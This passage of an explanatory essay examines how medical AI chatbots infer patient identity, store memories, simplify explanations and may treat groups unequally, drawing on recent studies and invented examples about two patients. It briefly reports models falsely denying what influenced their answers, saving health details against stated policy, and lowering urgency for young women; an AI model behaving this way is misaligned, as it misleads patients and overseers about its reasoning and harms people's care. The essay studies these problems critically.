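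Indirect requests revealed more. When a user who had discussed such topics asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes could also override what users had said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

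The probe results may exaggerate how much these guesses matter. Before taking each reading, the researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, which prompts the model to guess. The readings therefore show what the model could infer, but not whether it would use the inference in an ordinary reply, for which the festival story is better evidence.

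Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested a remedy called steering, which adjusts the models' internal numbers as they write. It worked well when the models were steered towards an identity the user had stated. When the user had stated no identity, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in reply to indirect requests.

Later studies have refined these tests. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares conversations that share the same topics and differ only in small cues, which separates the effect of a cue from the effect of the topic. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements of identity produce more bias than subtle cues. A chatbot that guesses a patient's group from a subtle cue and saves the guess as an explicit label could therefore increase bias.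 *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tests such saved labels by presenting a user's name or race to the model as a stored memory.

Most of this research is not about medicine, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding a line about the patient's demographic group to fixed clinical questions changed 20.3% of answers. Its prompts were deliberately artificial and stated the group outright, and some answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had repeated the question without the added line. None of these studies measured whether the strongest models of late 2026 change their medical advice when they only guess the patient's group.

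Outsiders would find this hard to test on a consumer product. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) points out that chatbot companies do not disclose whether location, past conversations, device or subscription affects a reply. If two accounts get different advice, a researcher can't tell whether the difference is useful personalisation, bias or chance.

### A good guess about the group, a poor guess about the patient

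Even an accurate guess about someone's group may be a poor guide to what that person wants. In an invented example, 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users belong to a cultural group, and the chatbot guesses correctly for 80% of members and 80% of non-members. Of the members, 30% want a relative to take part in medical decisions, compared with 15% of non-members. Within each group, the chatbot is equally likely to classify someone as a member whether or not they want this.

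The chatbot flags 160 of the 200 members, but also 160 of the 800 non-members. Of these 320 people, 72 (22.5%) want a relative involved, 48 of them members and 24 non-members. If the chatbot treated everyone it flagged as wanting this, it would be wrong about more than three quarters of them. It would also miss 108 of the 180 users who do want a relative involved.

Now suppose the chatbot asks the flagged users directly, and their answers are right 95% of the time. About 68 of the 72 people who want a relative involved say yes, and about 12 of the other 248 say yes by mistake, so a yes is right about 85% of the time.

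Most of that improvement comes from asking the question. If the chatbot skipped the guess and asked all 1,000 users, a yes would still be right about 81% of the time, and the chatbot would find 171 of the 180 people who want a relative involved. It would have to ask more people, but one extra question is a small burden when the choice matters.

The result depends on honest answers. If embarrassment or politeness reduced their accuracy to 80%, a yes from a flagged user would be right only about 54% of the time. That is still far better than the guess alone, but the drop shows why the wording of the question matters.

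Some inferences are harmless and useful. If Linh writes in Vietnamese, the system can reply in Vietnamese without guessing anything about her values. If she seems confused by a question, it can ask a simpler one. In both cases, the system responds to something she has done, and she can easily correct it straight away.

### What systems remember

Memory spares patients from repeating themselves. In a typical system, a language model extracts short statements from a conversation and stores them. The system later adds to the model's prompt any statements that seem relevant, so they influence the next reply.

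*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that talks by phone with patients who have chronic illnesses. After each call, a language model updates existing memories, deletes outdated ones and adds new ones. It then discards sensitive content such as passwords and political views.

It is unclear whether this helps patients. Only 250 of 4,415 calls used any memories, probably because most patients had just one call in the study. Each additional memory was associated with a call about 2.5 minutes longer, but only half a minute longer among completed calls. Patients were not significantly more satisfied. Hippocratic AI, which makes the system, ran the study and interprets longer calls as greater engagement. But longer calls also give the system more chances to mention a memory, so call length may explain memory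 use rather than the reverse.

Consumer chatbots save a lot of information without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request. It had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

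*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they may have missed some indirect ones. Still, the pattern is convincing because the results were so close for very different groups of users.

Zaman and Hoque also classified 41% of the memories as containing health information, but most of these held details such as age, gender or occupation. Symptoms made up only 4% of the health-related memories, compared with 16% of the health-related conversations, so ChatGPT saved symptoms fairly selectively.

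When ChatGPT did save a symptom, the record could outlast the illness. One memory described a "persistent dry cough" as an ongoing condition. Another recorded that the user lived in an area without public transport and had lost electricity. The audit covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory, so the current version may save different things.

### How an old label persists

Suppose a chatbot saves the statement "Linh has no car" in March, and in November her daughter, who drives, moves in with her. Linh then asks about a mild but persistent cough. The chatbot retrieves the old statement and offers her only a telephone appointment. She doesn't mention her daughter because she doesn't know that transport affected the offer.

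Many systems look for memories similar in meaning to the current question. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that similarity alone cannot establish whether a memory is still true. "Takes lisinopril" and "stopped taking lisinopril" are both relevant to a question about blood pressure medicine, but only one can be current.

*MedCache* (2026) describes this as the main way that long-term medical memory fails. *MedGraph* (2026) suggests that the main failure depends on the system, having found missing or unclear current information in only 24 of the 150 failures it sampled. *MedGraph* also warns that a system can mistake a relative's illness for the patient's own, which could easily happen to Linh if her daughter used the same account to ask about asthma.

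Outdated reassurance can be more dangerous than an outdated fact. One scenario in *MemEvoBench* (2026) involves a user who has had the "same old" breathlessness a few times a year. A system that remembers earlier reassurance may play down a much worse attack.

Memory can also preserve a patient's mistaken beliefs. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had simulated users express a misconception, saved the conversation in one of three commercial memory systems, and then asked GPT-5.2 a related question. On science and medical questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly, it adopted the user's mistake 2.6–3.7% of the time with saved memories, compared with 1.1% when it received the whole earlier conversation instead. On moral questions, the rate rose from about 6% to as much as 41%.

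The effect on medical advice is probably small, then, but the likely cause is worth fixing. The memory systems tended to save what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. Also saving the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole exchange, reduced the problem. Having the user acknowledge the mistake helped too, because the system could then save the acknowledgement.

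Connected medical records have some advantages over saved remarks because their entries usually include a date and the name of a clinician or clinic. They could also help patients who have laboratory results in one portal and visit notes in another, as *Solidarity or Segregation?* describes.

But records can bring back stigmatising descriptions from old notes. They also contain the least information about people who have received the least care, so a system should not treat a missing diagnosis as a sign of good health.

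### What patient control would require

**Consent** has to cover what a system saves as well as what it uses. When Linh agrees to a memory feature at sign-up, she can't foresee that a remark about the bus will affect the care it offers her months later. When she mentions the bus, the system could ask, "Shall I remember that you need a ride to appointments?" To avoid asking too often, it could ask only about sensitive or lasting facts and forget most of the rest when the conversation ends.

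The **display** should show patients where each memory came from. *PIA* (2026), a health agent already in use, records the patient's own words, the date of the event and the date the patient mentioned it. If Linh saw the line "On 3 March, you said you had no car", she would notice at once that it was out of date. The system should show her this line when it uses the memory, since few patients will regularly check a settings page. Xie and colleagues recommend that personal health systems also show which data they used, how recent those data are and how long the company keeps them.

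The software should produce this display from its own log of what it added to the prompt. Asking the model what influenced its answer would be less reliable, given the false denials in Kantharuban's experiment. The log can show that the model received a memory, though not how much the memory affected the reply.

A **correction** should not always erase the earlier entry. A doctor may need to know that a patient once took a medicine and why she stopped. *MedGraph* recommends keeping earlier states and identifying the current one, while the system that Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe overwrites an old memory with an updated one. Keeping the history makes sense for medicines and allergies, but less so for a wrong guess about a patient's race or wealth, which was never part of her medical history. If the mistake comes from a connected hospital record, the patient also has to get the hospital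 to correct it, or the chatbot may import it again.

**Deletion** must also cover anything the system derived from the original statement. OpenAI's newer memory feature, called "dreaming", combines information from many conversations in the background. If a patient deleted a conversation about her electricity, a summary describing her as poor could remain unless the system had recorded which conversations the summary came from. Removing her name would not be enough either. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) warns that models can infer personal traits from the remaining text.

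People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which is how Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT histories. But a file of chat logs is little help to a patient who wants to correct one wrong statement before asking her next question. Linh would need controls that work in Vietnamese, and by voice if she prefers, so that she could tell the chatbot, "My daughter drives me now," and have it replace the old entry.

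## Fitting the explanation to the patient

Suppose a doctor diagnoses both Linh and Carol with a narrowed heart artery and sends them home with tablets. Each asks a chatbot what her instructions mean. Linh may want a few short sentences in Vietnamese, while Carol may want to know how the tablets work.

The wording, length, order, examples and tone of the two explanations can differ. The diagnosis, risks, treatment options, doses and warning signs should stay the same, because both women need them to make decisions and stay safe. A developer can list these facts and check that every version contains them. Tone is harder to check, since it can change how a patient interprets a fact. "Call an ambulance" and "you may want to consider an ambulance" recommend the same action, but the second makes it sound optional.

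Linh can still choose how much she hears. If she doesn't want statistics about her illness, the system can leave them out until she asks, though it should tell her what to do if the tightness returns. It shouldn't assume she wants less information just because she writes little English.

### One instruction at two reading levels

Here is an invented instruction about nitroglycerin, a medicine that relieves chest pain from a narrowed heart artery.

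| Version | Text | Reading ease | US school grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | If chest discomfort recurs, discontinue all activity and place one nitroglycerin tablet under the tongue. If symptoms persist after five minutes, contact emergency services immediately. | 11 | 15 |
| Plain | If your chest hurts or feels tight again, stop what you are doing. Put one nitroglycerin tablet under your tongue. If you still feel it after five minutes, call an ambulance right away. | 78 | 5 |

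Both versions give the same symptom, medicine, dose, waiting time and emergency action. The plain one is longer, but its words are shorter. The first score comes from the Flesch reading-ease formula, in which a higher number means easier text:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The plain version has 33 words, 3 sentences and 46 syllables, which gives 206.8 − 11.2 − 117.9, or about 78. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the same two ratios to estimate a US school grade, so there a higher number means harder text:

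Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Neither formula measures meaning. If the plain version told Linh to take nine tablets instead of one, its scores would be the same. Deleting "nitroglycerin" would raise its reading ease from 78 to 88, but Linh would no longer know which bottle to open. The formulas are also designed for English. Written Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so a program that treats spaces as word boundaries would count nearly every word as one syllable.

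The scores are still useful for spotting text that is far too hard. Experts recommend writing for patients at or below a sixth- to eighth-grade level, according to *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a 2006 estimate that 36% of American adults have limited health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude models' explanations of diagnoses scored at about grades 9 to 13.

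### Training a model to write at a chosen level

Developers can train a model to follow instructions about reading level. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to simplify a text, paraphrase it or draw a conclusion from it, at the reading level named in each instruction. They then asked the model for medical text at every grade level from 1 to 12 and measured the results with four readability formulas.

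The trained model missed the requested grade by 2.0 grades on average, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4. Llama 3 without this training wrote at about the same level regardless of the grade requested. Two medical experts preferred the trained model's text in 71.7% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 23.3%. Clarity improved most at grade 2, the lowest level they rated.

But some of the simplified text lost important facts. The model turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which Tran and colleagues point out sounds like an injury. It also leaves out "increasing", and worsening chest pain can be a reason to seek urgent care. In an example they present as a success, a description of a spinal X-ray with injected dye became "a special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside". This is easier to read but omits the dye, which a patient who has reacted badly to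 such a dye needs to know about.

The harder versions could also contain more information. The grade 2 version of a note about a follow-up visit included only that the doctor would see the patient again in three months. The grade 11 version added that the doctor would assess the condition and might adjust the treatment. Neither detail was in the original note, so the model invented a reason for the visit and gave it only to the more fluent reader.

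No patients or caregivers took part in the study. It shows better control of reading level and a strong preference among two experts, but it does not show that patients understood more.

### Rewriting until the text passes

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) controls reading level without training a model. Its system, MediClear, answers questions about diabetes using passages from trusted sources such as the World Health Organization. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini list about 30 plain-language substitutions, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", and require every sentence to have fewer than 14 words.

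A program then calculates the answer's grade level. If it is above 6, the program checks whether long sentences or long words are the main cause and prompts the model to fix that problem, up to three times. On 30 general questions, the average fell from grade 7.1 to 4.3, and all but one answer met the target. On ten harder questions, the average fell from 11.8 to 5.0.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the instructions for the ordinary answers specified a "formal and academic" tone suited to a professional. A chatbot whose ordinary answers were already meant for patients would have had less room to improve.

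The lexicon can also change the meaning of an explanation. It replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test", although glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. A patient who also checks her blood sugar with a daily finger prick could confuse the two tests. Replacing "prevent" with "stop" could make a medicine that lowers the risk of a heart attack sound like a guarantee against one. Because the list is short and fixed, a clinician could review and correct every entry, which isn't possible with the patterns a model learns in training.

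Ten people gave MediClear's answers an average of 4.8 out of 5 for ease of understanding. Kafle and colleagues didn't test what they understood, so the evidence is better scores and favourable opinions.

### Checking whether the patient has understood

A chatbot can also check whether a patient understood its explanation. It should ask questions that the patient can't answer with a polite yes, such as "What will you do if your chest still feels tight after five minutes?" Linh's answer can reveal a misunderstanding. Clinicians call this method teach-back.

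Jang and colleagues built a small chatbot that discusses hospital discharge notes with patients and asks them questions. They first trained it on conversations written by AI. Next, the chatbot explained notes to patients simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Each simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test, and its score became the chatbot's reward. The training therefore rewards how well a simulated patient understands the note, whereas MedReadCtrl and MediClear aim for a reading level.

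The reading level of the chatbot's replies fell from grade 10.8 to 7.6 after it learned from the example conversations, then to 7.2 after it trained for the reward. Most of the simplification therefore came from imitating the examples. Training for the reward also shortened the replies, perhaps because extra detail confused the simulated patients.

The researchers then tested it on 13 students, who played patients and discussed a discharge note for 15 minutes. Those who talked with the chatbot answered 72% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65% for those taught by another student and 75% for those taught by an expert. With only four or five students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Groups with higher test results also had higher average health literacy scores. All three averages were near the top of the scale, so the experiment provides little evidence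 about patients who struggle with medical information.

### What readers learn from simplified letters

Larger studies have tested how well people understand AI-written discharge letters, which explain a hospital stay and what to do afterwards. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults recruited online read either a conventional letter or one that GPT-4 wrote to be accessible. The median comprehension score was 4 with the GPT-4 letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. This is good evidence that rewriting can improve real understanding, although the readers were not patients trying to follow their own instructions.

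In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 letters to standardised patients, people who play a patient's role. The letters helped most with medicines and practical arrangements. For preventing complications, the share of points that participants could state in full rose only from 26.7% to 29.9%, according to the trade article *AI patient letters improve discharge understanding*. Clearer wording may be enough to explain when to take a tablet, but preventing a complication often requires patients to understand why a risk arises. A conversation, with questions and corrections, might help more here than another rewrite.

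Making patients feel they understand is easier than improving their actual understanding. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, simplified text made people feel they understood more, but the study left tests of their knowledge to future research. *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which patients also reported a benefit, especially those with limited health literacy. That is encouraging, but confidence can be harmful if the text is wrong. Scimex's *Could AI be used to make discharge summaries easier for patients to understand* reported that when an AI reworded 50 discharge summaries, some of the new versions left out potentially important details or contained errors.

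In late 2025, Hasani, Richter and colleagues wrote in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* that the effect of such rewriting on conversations in real care was untested. They planned two randomised trials with neurosurgery patients. NYU Langone Health's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* describes a completed trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to receive AI-written instructions alongside the usual ones.

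### Better explanations for patients who need them less

A system that adapts to each patient may adapt better to some than to others. In *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 18 models, including GPT-5-mini, explained discharge instructions to simulated patients who differed in health literacy, education and emotional style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the conversations.

Most models communicated better with patients who had high health literacy, although patients with low health literacy most needed explanations fitted to them. Replies to the high-literacy patients were clearer and more personal, and they made better use of teaching strategies such as checking for questions. Yao and colleagues suggest that these patients gave the models clearer messages to respond to. The written summaries that the models produced afterwards were about equally accurate and complete for both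 groups.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had a wider gap in clarity and delivery between patients with high and low literacy. Larger models generally communicated better, so patients with low literacy probably benefited too, but less. Choosing a smaller model to narrow the gap would therefore probably make communication worse for both groups. This pattern is based on only six models from one developer, and the trend in the average gap across all measures narrowly missed statistical significance.

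We also can't conclude much about understanding from the multiple-choice test the simulated patients took. They answered 53% of the questions correctly even after talking to the weakest model, which communicated very poorly. Each question had three options, one of them irrelevant, so a patient who ruled that one out and guessed between the other two would get about half right.

Anxious patients also received more supportive replies than those who avoided the subject. A patient who changes the subject may be just as frightened, so a system that responds only to open distress could overlook her.

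### Harder text for some groups

In *DischargeSim*, patients' behaviour could have influenced the models' replies. Kondrup and Imouza (2025) tested in *Dr. Bias* whether stating a patient's identity was enough to change the replies. They generated medical questions without telling the model who was asking, then put a short description of the patient before each question. The descriptions combined four age groups, three sex categories and seven ethnic groups. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote 42,000 answers.

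Answers for intersex patients, whose sex characteristics don't fit typical definitions of male or female, had an average reading ease of −3.5, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. Across all five medical topics, answers for American Indian or Alaska Native patients were the hardest to read, followed closely by those for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The differences were larger for combinations of sex and ethnicity.

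The scores look oddly high, with an average grade level of 22.5 for men and 24.6 for intersex patients, far beyond the end of university. Solving the two Flesch formulas together for these averages gives sentences of about 41 and 44 words. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, but they often write lists, and a program may count a list without full stops as one sentence. Kafle and colleagues had to correct this problem in MediClear.

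Longer lists can't explain the whole difference, because by the same calculation about two thirds of the reading-ease gap between men and intersex patients came from longer words. These may have been harder medical terms or just repeated uses of words such as "intersex". The study is a reason to check whether newer models write harder text for some groups, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Who gets a warmer reply

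A complete explanation can still feel cold. In *DischargeSim*, GPT-5-mini scored 4.96 out of 5 for covering the necessary content but only 2.82 for responding to emotions. A test that checks only medical facts could easily miss differences in warmth between patient groups.

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's replies to people seeking mental health support on Reddit. GPT-4 also guessed each person's race from their post. A separate program trained to recognise empathy scored replies 2–13% lower when GPT-4 had guessed that the person was Black than when GPT-4 could not guess their race. Replies from other Reddit users showed a similar gap.

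The gap almost disappeared in a more controlled experiment. The researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added statements or hints that the writer was a Black or White man or woman. Across these versions, the average empathy score ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55 for GPT-4's replies, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for replies from human volunteers. Much of the gap on real posts may therefore have come from what people wrote about or how they wrote. If so, hiding a patient's race from the model would do little to reduce it.

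Telling GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account seemed to help. With that prompt, Gabriel and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in empathy between racial groups, but a gap remained when they told the model not to use this information. The sample included only 47 posts from people GPT-4 classified as White, so the study could have missed a small difference. Neither prompt removed the gap for the older GPT-3.5.

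A newer test covers more groups and models. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) paired 300 real accounts of emotional experiences with 315 descriptions of the user's age, gender and culture. They gave the pairs to GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. When the description mentioned only culture, all four models showed less empathy towards users from "Confucian" cultures, a category that includes much of East Asia. The effects of individual labels generally shrank when the description combined age, gender and culture, so testing one label at a time may exaggerate the effect on a real person.

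The replies also contained stereotypes. Llama-3-70B used the words "filial" and "piety" unusually often with users from Confucian cultures, although the underlying accounts were the same for everyone. Someone upset about an argument with her mother might feel understood if a chatbot acknowledged a duty she had mentioned, but if the chatbot brought up the duty first, it would be telling her how people like her are supposed to feel.

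Malik and colleagues ask whether equal empathy should mean the same reply for everyone. It probably shouldn't, since some people want comfort and others want practical help. But the program scored replies on particular signs of empathy, such as expressing warmth and exploring feelings, so it could have given a low score to a restrained reply that the patient preferred. Only patients can tell us whether that happened.

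### Why replying in a patient's dialect can offend

When a patient writes in Vietnamese, a reply in Vietnamese helps them understand it. But copying a patient's dialect changes the tone of a reply more than its clarity, because someone who writes in African American English, for example, can usually read mainstream English. The system still has to understand the dialect, which some models interpret less accurately than mainstream English.

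In *Towards conversational assistants for health applications*, Tayal, Salunke and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write conversations between African American heart failure patients and a health educator. They told the models to have the patient use African American English and the educator use standard English. In some conversations the educator used African American English too, telling one patient to spread out drinks "so you ain't guzzlin' too much at once".

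Tayal and colleagues warn that imitating a patient's dialect can seem disrespectful when the speaker doesn't normally use it. A chatbot has no dialect of its own, so a patient who hears it imitate hers may conclude that it has guessed her race. The imitation may also sound like mockery, which many Black Americans have experienced elsewhere.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted an LLM to use. For most situations, participants preferred either mainstream English or an option to switch. They were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages than in formal contexts such as email. None of the situations was medical, but a consultation about chest pain is probably closer to the formal ones. Most participants had attended college, so their preferences may not represent those of all Black patients.

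The researchers also had 228 Black Americans judge samples of real and AI-written text. On average, they didn't find the AI's African American English mocking or offensive. But they thought GPT-4o-mini's text contained more features of the dialect than transcripts of real speakers did, and they slightly agreed that Llama 3's imitations of social media posts were mocking. Even if ratings are good on average, a few replies could still badly damage a patient's trust.

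A sensible default is for the system to understand the patient's dialect and answer in plain, friendly mainstream English, with a setting for anyone who wants something else. The patient then chooses the style, and the system doesn't have to guess her identity.

### Food, home remedies and family decisions

Culture can affect what advice a patient is able or willing to follow. The system can respect a patient's culture by responding to what the patient has told it. Tayal and colleagues consider it fine for a chatbot to discuss watermelon and okra when the patient asks whether they count towards a daily fluid limit. If the chatbot brought up those foods because the patient was African American, it would be stereotyping.

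The line is easy to cross. In another of their conversations, a patient asked about fried chicken and pork ribs, saying only that they had eaten them all their life. The educator replied that these foods were part of the patient's "cultural and personal food habits". The model, which had information about the patient's race, added the reference to culture. It could have suggested baking the chicken without commenting on where the habit came from.

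A culturally familiar reply can still be medically wrong. The same educator recommended drinking more water, although Tayal and colleagues note that heart failure patients usually need to limit fluids. A developer has to check medical accuracy separately from cultural fit.

The system should ask everyone about home remedies with the same question, "Are you using anything else for this, such as teas, herbs or supplements?" If Linh says she drinks a herbal tea, the system should ask what is in it, because some herbs interact with heart medicines. If the tea is safe for her, she can keep drinking it alongside her tablets. If it isn't, the system should say so clearly and explain why. Either way, it must tell her that tea can't replace nitroglycerin or an ambulance.

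The system can also ask both women whether they want anyone else involved in a decision. Guessing from a patient's culture would often be wrong, as the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000 users showed. If Linh names her daughter, the system can prepare an explanation for the daughter too, with the same risks and options. It should still ask Linh what she wants, preferably when her daughter isn't translating. Linh may leave the choice to her daughter, but the system shouldn't decide that for her.

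## Which differences between patients may change the advice

A system can explain the same advice to Linh and Carol in different words, but it needs a stronger reason to give them different advice. A workable rule is that advice may depend on a patient's clinical facts, stated preferences and actual circumstances. It may depend on race, sex or other group membership only where evidence shows that the membership is clinically relevant.

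### Three tests of the rule

Pregnancy is the clearest example of a difference that should change the advice. In the second half of pregnancy, a bad headache with blurred vision can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, so the patient needs care the same day. She should also avoid ibuprofen, which many other people with a headache can take. Both changes depend on a clinical fact, her pregnancy, rather than on her sex. The system should use sex and age only to decide whom to ask about pregnancy, and it should ask anyone who could be pregnant instead of guessing from a name.

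Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a patient's result would be 18 without the multiplier, recording the patient as Black raises it to 20.9. In the United States, adults start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier would delay when this patient's waiting time starts. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race.

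The multiplier was based on evidence from the studies that produced the equation, in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. But race stood in for something nobody had measured, and the equation applied the average difference to every Black patient. An average difference between groups is therefore not enough to satisfy the rule. The new equation leaves out race, but it tends to estimate kidney function slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race. Identity should therefore be a last resort, for cases where nobody can measure or ask about what it stands for.

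Linh's lack of a car is a circumstance. Urgency here means the latest time by which a doctor should see her. That time depends on her illness, so having no car changes only the plan for getting her there. If both women need to see a doctor tonight, Carol can drive after dinner, while Linh may have to call an ambulance now because the last bus has gone. Offering Linh a telephone appointment next week breaks the rule because it moves the deadline.

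### When a true statistic lowers the urgency

Some real differences between groups still lead to bad advice. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) reused the case of headache and blurred vision from the six-language test almost unchanged, varying only the patient's stated gender and age. Three models answered each version 30 times.

| Model | Young women sent to emergency room | Men of the same age sent to emergency room |
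|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain without a tumour, which is linked to women of childbearing age. They gave men a more general diagnosis that left open the possibility of a tumour or other mass. They rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10, and their advice no longer differed by sex at age 65.

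A loose reading of the rule would allow this, because the evidence makes sex relevant to the diagnosis. But urgency depends on which dangerous causes remain possible, and the most likely cause may not be one of them. Suppose that 10% of men and 5% of young women with these symptoms had a problem needing treatment the same day, and that doctors would send anyone with a risk above 2% for same-day care. The women's risk would be half the men's, but the advice would be the same. The more likely diagnosis can also permanently damage a patient's sight, and if she is pregnant, the same symptoms could mean pre-eclampsia.

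Wong recommends separating urgency from group statistics. Taken literally, this goes too far, because chest pain is rightly more worrying at 60 than at 20. A narrower rule would let a group statistic lower the urgency only if it makes every dangerous cause rare enough to disregard. The experiment covers only one set of symptoms, so we don't know how often models let group statistics lower the urgency when they shouldn't.

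### Ignoring identity or recognising it

The simplest way to prevent such mistakes would be for the AI to ignore patients' identity altogether. An auditor could check this rule without settling any medical argument. The rule would also prevent exceptions that later turn out to be wrong, such as the kidney multiplier, which looked well supported for years. Race is also a poor guide to an individual's body, much as culture was a poor guide to whether a particular patient wanted a relative involved.

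Ignoring identity can also hurt people. A pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, often reads too high on darker skin, so a reading of 93% can mean less oxygen in a Black patient's blood than in a White patient's. A system that treats the two readings identically will be less accurate for the Black patient. Withholding identity doesn't make a system neutral either. In Kantharuban's experiment, users who gave no clue to their race got roughly the same recommendations as White users.

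Wang and colleagues, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently when the context warrants it. They separate questions of fact, such as whom a law covers, from questions of value. They also warn that common methods of reducing bias can weaken difference awareness. A model trained to always ignore race might also ignore the fact that pulse oximeters are less accurate on darker skin.

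The case for recognising differences is stronger in medicine, provided that anyone who wants an exception must justify it. Even when a difference matters, the system can often avoid using race. A pulse oximeter's accuracy depends on skin tone, so the system could tell every patient that the device may read too high on darker skin, and rely less on borderline readings.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

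To test a system for fairness, auditors have to turn these views into numbers. One measure, called demographic parity, requires that each group receive a recommendation equally often. Another requires equal error rates, so that the system misses emergencies and raises false alarms as often in one group as in another. A third requires that advice to go to hospital be right equally often in each group.

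These measures conflict when one group is sicker than another. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 100 emergencies in the first and 50 in the second. A system catches 90% of the emergencies in each group and wrongly sends in 10% of the other patients.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 90 | 45 |
| Others sent to hospital | 90 | 95 |
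| Share of the group sent | 18% | 14% |
| Share of those sent who needed to go | 50% | 32% |

The two groups have equal error rates but differ on the other two measures. To send the same share of both groups, the system would have to miss more emergencies in the first or raise more false alarms in the second. Even a perfect system would send twice as many people from the first group, so demographic parity is a poor goal for triage.

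The most useful measure is how often the AI under-triages patients with the same need, or treats their condition as less urgent than it is, because a missed emergency does the most harm. If this rate differs between groups, the developer should bring every group down to the lowest rate, not close the gap by letting the lower rates rise.

An identity-swap audit presents the same case several times, changing only the patient's identity, and checks whether the advice changes. Such audits are common partly because, unlike measuring error rates, they do not require a correct answer for every case. However, a system that gives everyone the same bad advice will pass.

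### How an identity-swap audit works

Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November 2026 for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an unusually careful audit. They ran some models in several settings, and used six pain cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician.

The cases used to audit a model for bias have to require it to make a judgment. In a pilot, the patients in the cases rated their own pain, and two of four models copied that rating every time. An audit using those cases would have found no bias in those two models because they weren't assessing pain themselves. Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

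**The swap** gave each patient one of eight identities, from four races and two sexes, and kept every other word the same. One version stated the race and sex. The other, used on the six new cases, only hinted at them through a name, with two names for each identity. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. Patients named Todd Walsh, the other White man's name, got ratings much like everyone else's. The differences between names were small and the researchers did not test them formally, but an audit using only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for a bias based on race and sex.

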